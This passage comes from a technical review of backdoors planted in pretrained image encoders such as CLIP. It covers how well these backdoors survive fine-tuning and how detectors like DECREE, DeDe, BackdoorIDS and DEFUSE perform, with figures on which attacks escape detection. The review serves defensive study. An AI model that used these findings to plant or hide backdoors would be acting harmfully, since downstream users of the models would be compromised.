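Some clean pictures directly counteract the backdoor. When the user's data included correctly labeled, untriggered copies of all the pictures to which the attacker had added the trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 99.65% to zero. With a quarter or half of those copies, the result varied widely between runs. An attacker who prepares the encoder with a popular public dataset therefore risks having the user undo the attack by accident.

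### What the attacker has to foresee

A trigger that survives full fine-tuning is tied more closely to its target. BadEncoder can use any mark as a trigger because the weights alone connect it to a class, whereas a TransTroj trigger has to resemble the class from the start, so a pattern fitted to leopards won't also work for sunflowers. The pattern also depends on the encoder, so Wang and colleagues obtained different triggers for the same class on different networks.

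Like BadEncoder, TransTroj requires the attacker to choose the class in advance and find pictures of it that the future classifier will recognise. When Wang and colleagues used a single picture of a dog instead of an average of ten, one choice of picture gave a success rate of 6.43% because the classifier did not recognise it as a dog.

*Poison-then-Hide* requires the attacker to plan even further ahead, because the attack also needs a small dataset from the user's family of tasks. The SVHN and MNIST results show that sharing the same ten class names is not enough if the images look too different. An attacker targeting both a hospital and a mapping company would presumably need data from both fields as well as two triggers, but the paper does not test an encoder prepared for several families of tasks.

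The extra data appears to matter because the encoder learns the user's kind of task along with the backdoor. Among the ResNet-50 encoders prepared for RESISC, those that had learned the ordinary task better tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). The argument for TransTroj is similar, in that the backdoor relies on features that the user's training also needs. But learning the task is not enough. Encoders altered by Hibernated Backdoor were already 68% accurate on RESISC before fine-tuning, yet the attack succeeded only 12.30% of the time afterwards.

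### Which kinds of retraining the experiments cover

Together, these studies cover frozen encoders, retraining of the last one or two layers, and full fine-tuning. They include only one run with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources and which many users prefer for large models. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices, so the user trains only A and B.

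*Poison-then-Hide* reports a run in which the user adapted a ResNet-18 encoder to images of house numbers by training 2.54% of its parameters. Accuracy was 96.21% and the attack's success rate was 54.98%, about the same as with full fine-tuning. There is no flip rate for this run. A single run on a small network is weak evidence of how the attack would fare on CLIP or DINOv2.

*Poison-then-Hide* lists other low-rank settings, prompt tuning and distillation as untested ways of adapting its encoders. Prompt tuning adds learned inputs without changing the encoder's weights, so a backdoor that works on a frozen encoder would probably survive it. But the paper's backdoor is meant to become active only when the user retrains the encoder, so it might stay dormant under prompt tuning. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, and if the user does this with only clean pictures, the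 training data includes no examples of how the old network responds to the trigger.

Full fine-tuning can change an encoder's weights a little or a lot. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate for each network and stopped after 20 passes over the training data, so TransTroj's near-perfect attack success rates do not show how well it would withstand larger updates or much longer training.

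## Tests of detection and removal

Most older backdoor defences examine a classifier and use its list of classes to organise their search, but an encoder has no such list. A user can still apply these defences to a classifier built on the encoder, or adapt them to the encoder itself. Jia and colleagues tried both against BadEncoder.

### Defences made for classifiers

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign a given class to any picture, and repeats this for every class. The pattern normally has to be large, but if a backdoor makes the classifier label pictures with a white square "priority sign", a small pattern is enough for that class. From the pattern sizes, the method computes an anomaly index, which measures how much the class with the smallest pattern stands out, and it reports a backdoor if the index exceeds 2.

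Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on backdoored encoders. The anomaly index was 1.940 for traffic signs, 1.340 for house numbers and 1.251 for STL10, so Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors, though it missed the traffic-sign one only narrowly.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They used BadEncoder to plant a backdoor aimed at the digit one, then built classifiers for the same three tasks on the altered encoder. The house-number classifier had an index of 2.18, high enough to reveal the backdoor. The STL10 and traffic-sign classifiers, which have no class for the digit one, scored 1.23 and 1.49. In a further test with the same target, Neural Cleanse missed only one encoder.

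Feng and colleagues treat this as a weakness because the person scanning has to know which task the attacker had in mind. But the attacker's intended victim has built a classifier for that task and can scan it. Neural Cleanse may therefore be more useful to that user than the BadEncoder results suggest, though its index is not dependable, since it was 1.340 in one test and 2.18 in a very similar one. A good result for one classifier also does not show that other classifiers built on the same encoder are safe.

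In the second defence, MNTD, the defender builds many clean and backdoored models, records their outputs on a chosen set of inputs, and trains a classifier on those outputs to tell the two groups apart. Jia and colleagues built 200 models of each kind. Their detectors were right 50% of the time on 20 downstream classifiers, which is no better than guessing. All 20 came from two encoders, one clean and one altered, so the test has fewer than 20 independent cases.

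Jia and colleagues also adapted MNTD to examine encoders directly, and its average accuracy was 52%. The test used only six encoders, too few to show whether the detector was useless or just mediocre. They acknowledge that more examples might help, since MNTD's developers used up to 2,048 models of each kind. But according to Feng and colleagues, creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive training takes 48 hours, so a single machine would need more than 11 years to create 2,048 of them.

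PatchGuard limits how much any small area of a picture can influence the classifier, rather than looking for a backdoor. For some pictures, it can prove that no patch below a given size would change a correct label. The share of test pictures with such a proof is the certified accuracy, which was zero on all three tasks in the BadEncoder tests.

The attack success rate still fell from above 98% to 56.34% on traffic signs, 59.89% on house numbers and 46.46% on STL10. PatchGuard therefore offered some protection but no guarantee. Jia and colleagues suspect that its guarantee is too pessimistic for backdoors, because it allows for a different patch on every picture, whereas a backdoor uses the same patch on all of them. They do not report the defended classifiers' accuracy on pictures without the trigger, so it is unknown whether the defense reduces it.

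### Searching the encoder for a trigger

Feng and colleagues propose DECREE, a method that needs no classes. It tests whether a small pattern can make the encoder produce similar embeddings for all pictures. The idea comes from a measurement on 1,024 CIFAR10 pictures. Adding the white square raised the average cosine similarity between their embeddings from 0.22 to 0.29 under a clean encoder, and from 0.24 to 0.99 under a backdoored one.

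The search starts from a random pattern t and a mask m. For each pixel, the mask gives the share, between 0 and 1, that the pattern replaces, so a picture x becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

(The published formula swaps m and 1 − m, which must be a slip, because the search would then favour large patterns.) The encoder f′ embeds a batch of N pictures with the pattern added, and the search adjusts m and t in small steps to solve

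$$\min \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q} s\big(f'(x'_p),\, f'(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

Here s is cosine similarity, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries. DECREE thus searches for the smallest pattern that gives all the pictures nearly the same embedding. It then divides the pattern's size by the largest possible size for a picture of those dimensions, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

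For the standard white square, which covers 9.8% of the picture, the search found a pattern with a size of only 0.037. Part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, so the defender does not need to recover all of it. The search takes about 15 to 20 seconds on a small encoder and works almost as well with 50 pictures as with 1,000. The pictures can come from outside the encoder's training data; STL10 pictures worked well for checking encoders trained on CIFAR10.

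Feng and colleagues tested 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones.

| Attack and encoder | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, trained on CIFAR10 | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| BadEncoder, trained on ImageNet | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| BadEncoder, CLIP | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| Poisoned captions, CLIP | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

In all three misses, the target was the word "one". Feng and colleagues think that a backdoor tied to many captions clusters the triggered images less tightly than if it were tied to a single picture.

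These results cover only strong backdoors. Feng and colleagues left out every BadEncoder model with a success rate below 99%, and they assume a small trigger that is the same on every picture. In tests outside these conditions, DECREE caught CorruptEncoder, with a pattern size of about 0.08, but missed CTRL and SSL-Backdoor, both at about 0.23. CTRL's trigger is not confined to a small area, and SSL-Backdoor's success rate in this test was below 10%, so there was little backdoor behavior to detect.

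Researchers have designed some attacks to evade detectors. Hou, Li and Yao found in *DeDe* (2024) that the detector DECREE missed an encoder altered by one of these attacks, DRUPE.

### What several triggers do to the search

Each encoder in the DECREE tests had a single target, so the effect of several triggers has to be inferred from the method. The search looks for a trigger that gives all pictures similar embeddings, whatever those embeddings are, and any one of the triggers does this.

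If an encoder has three triggers, a perfect search finds the smallest pattern that activates any of them. Adding triggers cannot increase the size of that pattern unless the triggers weaken one another, so in principle an encoder with several backdoors should be at least as easy to flag as an encoder with one.

In Feng and colleagues' single-trigger tests, the pattern size was 0.037 for a white square, 0.082 for a green one and 0.081 for a purple one. If an encoder contained all three, as in Jia and colleagues' tests with several targets, the search would probably settle on the white square because its pattern is the smallest. However, the search can get stuck because it starts from a random pattern and improves it step by step. Early on, it might combine pieces of two triggers that lead to different targets. Repeating the search from several starting points would reduce this risk with little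 extra computation.

The user would then know that the encoder has a backdoor, but not how many it has or which classes they target. That is enough for a user willing to discard the encoder. If the user wants to repair it, removing the white square's effect could leave the green and purple squares working, so the user would have to repeat the search after each repair until it no longer found a small pattern.

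### Checking pictures one at a time

Defenders can also keep the encoder and inspect each incoming picture. The number of triggers then matters much less, because the check only tests whether that picture's embedding fits its content.

DeDe detects triggered pictures with a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into pictures. The defender trains it on unlabelled images to reconstruct each whole picture from the suspect encoder's embedding and a random tenth of the picture. At test time the decoder typically receives only about 1% of the picture, so it must rely on the embedding. If a picture of a horse with a white square has the embedding of a priority sign, the reconstruction will not look much like the horse. DeDe flags a picture when the squared difference between its pixels and those of the reconstruction exceeds 1.5 times the average during training.

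The training images can come from the same kind of data the encoder was trained on or from a public collection, and a few of them may contain the trigger. Hou and colleagues tested both options on encoders trained with SimCLR and on CLIP. Half the test images had a trigger. Each cell gives the share of triggered images detected, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Decoder trained on similar images | Decoder trained on STL10 |
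|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1% / 6.9% | 97.2% / 2.8% |
| CTRL | 87.2% / 12.8% | 88.1% / 13.3% |
| DRUPE | 97.6% / 2.4% | 92.1% / 7.9% |
| Poisoned captions, CLIP | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP | 85.0% / 14.9% | 72.1% / 27.9% |

In nine of the ten cells, the two rates add up to almost exactly 100%. When half the pictures have a trigger, this happens only if the detector flags half of all pictures. A threshold fixed in advance would be unlikely to do that so consistently, so Hou and colleagues probably set it using the test pictures. A user does not know what share of incoming pictures has a trigger, so they might get worse results.

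*BackdoorIDS* needs only the encoder and the picture under test, not any training images. It divides the picture into 256 patches and hides them one by one in random order, embedding the picture again at each step. The embedding of a clean picture tends to drift gradually as content disappears. The embedding of a triggered picture hardly moves while the trigger still works, because the trigger outweighs the rest of the picture. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, the embedding jumps to a position that reflects the picture's real content.

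To detect the jump, the method groups embeddings that lie close together and flags the picture if they form more than one group. It uses only the first three quarters of the sequence, because a clean picture's embedding also shifts sharply when almost none of the picture remains. The distance threshold for grouping is the average distance among the first five embeddings, multiplied by a constant. This constant was 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, so the user has to choose a value that suits the encoder.

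The paper also retested DeDe with a decoder trained on STL10. In these tests, 5% of the pictures had a trigger. The cells again give detections and false alarms.

| Attack | Test pictures | BackdoorIDS | DeDe, retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | House numbers | 95.78% / 17.38% | 89.01% / 18.50% |
| DRUPE | Traffic signs | 82.75% / 19.18% | 69.94% / 20.94% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 93.08% / 28.38% | 70.20% / 25.26% |
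| BadCLIP, vision transformer | ImageNet | 95.84% / 25.76% | 55.12% / 27.97% |
| BadVision | COCO | 97.00% / 23.78% | 7.00% / 29.68% |

BackdoorIDS detected more of the triggered pictures than DeDe in every row. On BadVision, DeDe flagged clean pictures four times as often as triggered ones. The 82.75% detection rate of BackdoorIDS on DRUPE somewhat understates its performance, because about half of the triggered pictures it missed did not fool the classifier.

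The false alarms reduce accuracy. If the system refuses every flagged picture and each refusal counts as an error, accuracy on ordinary house numbers falls from 79.11% to 65.69%, while the attack success rate falls from 99.48% to 4.53%. Hou and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy for DeDe, but they measured accuracy after filtering a contaminated training set, which is a different test. The extra computing time is a smaller drawback. BackdoorIDS took 0.03 seconds per picture on a small encoder and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA, which takes almost ten seconds to answer.

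### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

*The Platonic Defense* compares the suspect encoder with trusted ones. Large encoders trained separately tend to group the same pictures together, even when their training methods differ. If trusted encoders place a picture among horses and the suspect encoder places it among priority signs, the mismatch is a possible sign of a backdoor.

The embeddings are not directly comparable because the encoders use different coordinates and often produce embeddings of different lengths. So the defender trains a small network that maps them all into a shared space and computes the average cosine similarity between the suspect embedding and the trusted ones. In a matched training example, all the embeddings come from one picture, while in a mismatched example the suspect embedding comes from one picture and the trusted ones from another. The network learns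 to give matched examples a low score, called the energy, and mismatched examples a high one. Training requires clean images but no labels or examples of the trigger.

The paper proves that, for an ideal energy function E\*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] \;\ge\; I(Z^s; Z^r)$$

where Zˢ is the suspect encoder's embedding, Zʳ stands for the trusted embeddings, and I is their mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The more the encoders have in common, the wider the guaranteed gap.

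But the proof is about random mismatches, so the method should be weakest where the classes are most alike. A horse that the trigger maps to "priority sign" is much like a random mismatch. If the trigger instead maps a speed-limit sign to a neighbouring speed limit, the false embedding lies close to the true one, and the mismatch may be hard to detect with the trusted encoders.

In tests on ImageNet, the paper reports an average AUC of 0.94 across seven attacks on image-only encoders and 0.95 across two on image-text encoders. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered picture gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC isn't tied to a particular threshold, users can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect.

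*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) combines a trusted encoder, DINOv2, with DeDe's reconstruction idea. The method retrains SDXL, a public image generator, to accept the suspect encoder's embedding in place of a text prompt. DINOv2 then embeds both the original picture and the generated one, and the method flags the picture if the two embeddings differ too much. The defender needs the generator, DINOv2 and a large collection of public images, but no information about the attack.

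Detection works much better when it compares embeddings from the trusted encoder instead of pixels. An embedding keeps little information about exact pixels, so even a good reconstruction of a horse may show it in another pose or against another background. Against BadEncoder, comparing pixels gave an AUC of 0.689, while comparing DINOv2 embeddings gave 0.931.

The table shows results for seven attacks. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that have a trigger. The last column gives the false alarm rate, calculated as R(1 − P)/P from the detection rate R and precision P. This formula assumes that half the test pictures had a trigger, as the scores of the least successful detectors suggest.

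| Attack | Triggered pictures detected | Precision | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 85.2% | 81.0% | 20% |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 77.0% | 23% |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 81.4% | 20% |
| Poisoned captions, CLIP | 98.0% | 92.3% | 8% |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 84.3% | 17% |
| DRUPE | 80.2% | 84.7% | 14% |
| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 83.2% | 19% |

For BadEncoder, this is about as good as BackdoorIDS, which needs far less equipment. But the tests used different encoders and images, so the figures can't show which method is better.

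Chen and colleagues also retested DeDe, which detected 69.2% of BadEncoder's triggered pictures with a precision of only 61.0%. They attribute the poor result to larger pictures, which were 224 pixels wide, while they say the original tests used pictures 64 pixels wide. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues had already used pictures 224 pixels wide for CLIP and detected the poisoned-caption attack perfectly. In the retest, DeDe caught 85.3% of the pictures from that attack, with a precision of 55.4%.

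### When triggered pictures are rare

A test in which half the pictures have a trigger flatters a detector. In ordinary use, almost every picture is clean, so even a moderate false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real detections. If a share π of pictures has a trigger and F is the false alarm rate, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

At BackdoorIDS's rates against BadEncoder, 85% of alarms are real when half the pictures have a trigger, 22% when one in twenty does, and about one in 180 when one in a thousand does. A website that sends flagged uploads to a human reviewer might cope with the false alarms for a while, but a vehicle that ignored one clean road sign in six would not be fit for use.

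Chen and colleagues tested defences on data in which only 1% of samples had a trigger, and let each defence remove at most 10% of the data. Almost all the defences failed. Only DEFUSE and DBCL (a detector that looks for unusual densities among embeddings) succeeded, and only against poisoned captions. Clean data can greatly improve detection. PatchSearch, an older method, found 23.1% of the poisoned samples in the SSL-Backdoor attack, but 98.3% when Chen and colleagues used 10,000 clean images to train an additional classifier that picks out poisoned samples.

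### Removing the backdoor's effect

Some methods try to clean every picture instead of refusing suspicious ones, so that the user still gets a label. SampDetox adds noise to a picture, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the trigger with it. In the tests reported in BackdoorIDS, SampDetox cut BadEncoder's success rate from 99.48% to 11.38%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79.11% to 63.52%. Against BadCLIP on a vision transformer, the success rate was still 46.57%, and accuracy fell from 61.39% to 49.34%.

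DEFUSE can also replace the picture with its generated version. This reduced the success rate of poisoned captions from 95.2% to 8.0%, but the classifier then labelled only 22.0% of the pictures correctly.

The Platonic Defense repairs the embedding rather than the picture. The defender adds noise to a suspect embedding, and a second network learns to restore it, using embeddings from trusted encoders as a guide. After repair, the seven attacks on image-only encoders succeeded 3.43% of the time on average, though one still succeeded 18.15% of the time. Accuracy was about 77% on clean pictures and averaged 66% on triggered ones, so the repair restored the correct label for most triggered pictures. Much of the information needed to do this must come from the trusted encoders, since the trigger had displaced it from the suspect embedding.

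All these methods leave the backdoor in the encoder. Distillation tries to leave it behind by training a new encoder, g, to copy the old one on clean pictures. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(g(x),\, f'(x)\big)$$

where D is a set of clean images. This has the same form as L2, the term that BadEncoder uses to preserve clean behaviour, but here no other term ties a trigger to a class.

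The drawback is that g learns only from the images in D. A user with a few thousand images cannot expect to copy everything CLIP learned from 400 million, and accuracy will fall most on the kinds of image that D lacks. MIMIC, a distillation method for pretrained encoders, is designed to get more out of limited data by estimating which of the old encoder's layers hold useful features and copying those.

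*Poison-then-Hide* tested seven defences on its own dormant backdoor. DECREE flagged none of the backdoored models. This is unsurprising if the trigger does not yet give different pictures similar embeddings, because DECREE's search then has no small pattern to find. MIMIC seemed to help at first, but the attack's success rate rose again by up to 47 percentage points after further training on clean data. MIMIC's new encoder had apparently inherited part of the backdoor. A low success rate straight after a repair is therefore poor evidence that the repair worked, at least for a user who intends to continue training.

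CLIP-Inspector did much better, flagging all five backdoored CLIP models and cutting the attack success rate to 2.15%. But five models are a small sample. A detector that catches only 55% of such models would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

### Encoders in public use

All the detection rates above come from encoders that researchers backdoored themselves. Feng and colleagues say they built their own because few were publicly available. Their results measure how well DECREE recognises known attacks, not how many of the encoders people download contain a backdoor.

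DECREE is fast enough to scan a large repository, but most of the encoders it flags could be clean. In tests, it wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean encoders, or 1.8%. At that rate, if ten encoders in a repository of 10,000 had a backdoor of the kind DECREE detects, a scan would flag nearly all ten, along with about 180 clean ones. Someone would have to examine about 190 encoders more closely before accusing any publisher. The false alarm rate in a real repository could be quite different, because the clean encoders in the test came from only a few architectures and training sets, whereas a repository contains many.

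### What a user can check

A user who has only the encoder can run BackdoorIDS on each incoming picture, but it raises many false alarms. DECREE needs some pictures, but public ones will do, so almost anyone who can run the encoder and compute gradients through it can use it. Finding a small pattern is a good reason to discard the encoder, but if DECREE finds none, the encoder may still have a faint trigger that covers the whole picture, or a dormant backdoor. The search is worth repeating after any fine-tuning.

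A user who has clean images can run further checks. With unlabelled images, the user can train DeDe's decoder, though the retests make its performance on large photographs uncertain. With labelled images, the user can build the intended classifier and run Neural Cleanse on it, which checks only the classes that matter for the task. An honest provider can take precautions during training, such as localized cropping, which a user cannot apply to a finished encoder.

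A trusted second encoder helps most when it is the original of the one under suspicion. If someone offers a copy of CLIP, the user can embed a few ordinary pictures with both versions. An exact copy gives the same embeddings apart from rounding. Both attacks that Liu and Zhang ran on CLIP moved clean embeddings by far more than rounding would, so this comparison would have exposed either one without any knowledge of the trigger. A difference shows that the file is not an exact copy, but it does not prove malice, since an honest publisher may have trained the copy further. The check cannot detect a backdoor that the provider planted in the original.

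If the trusted encoder is a different model, the user can apply the Platonic Defense or DEFUSE. For everyday photographs, it would often be simpler to use only the trusted encoder. Comparing the two makes more sense when the suspect encoder can do something the trusted one cannot, such as analyzing images of tissue samples. But a general encoder may represent these images poorly. The two encoders then have less in common, so a disagreement between them is weaker evidence of a trigger.
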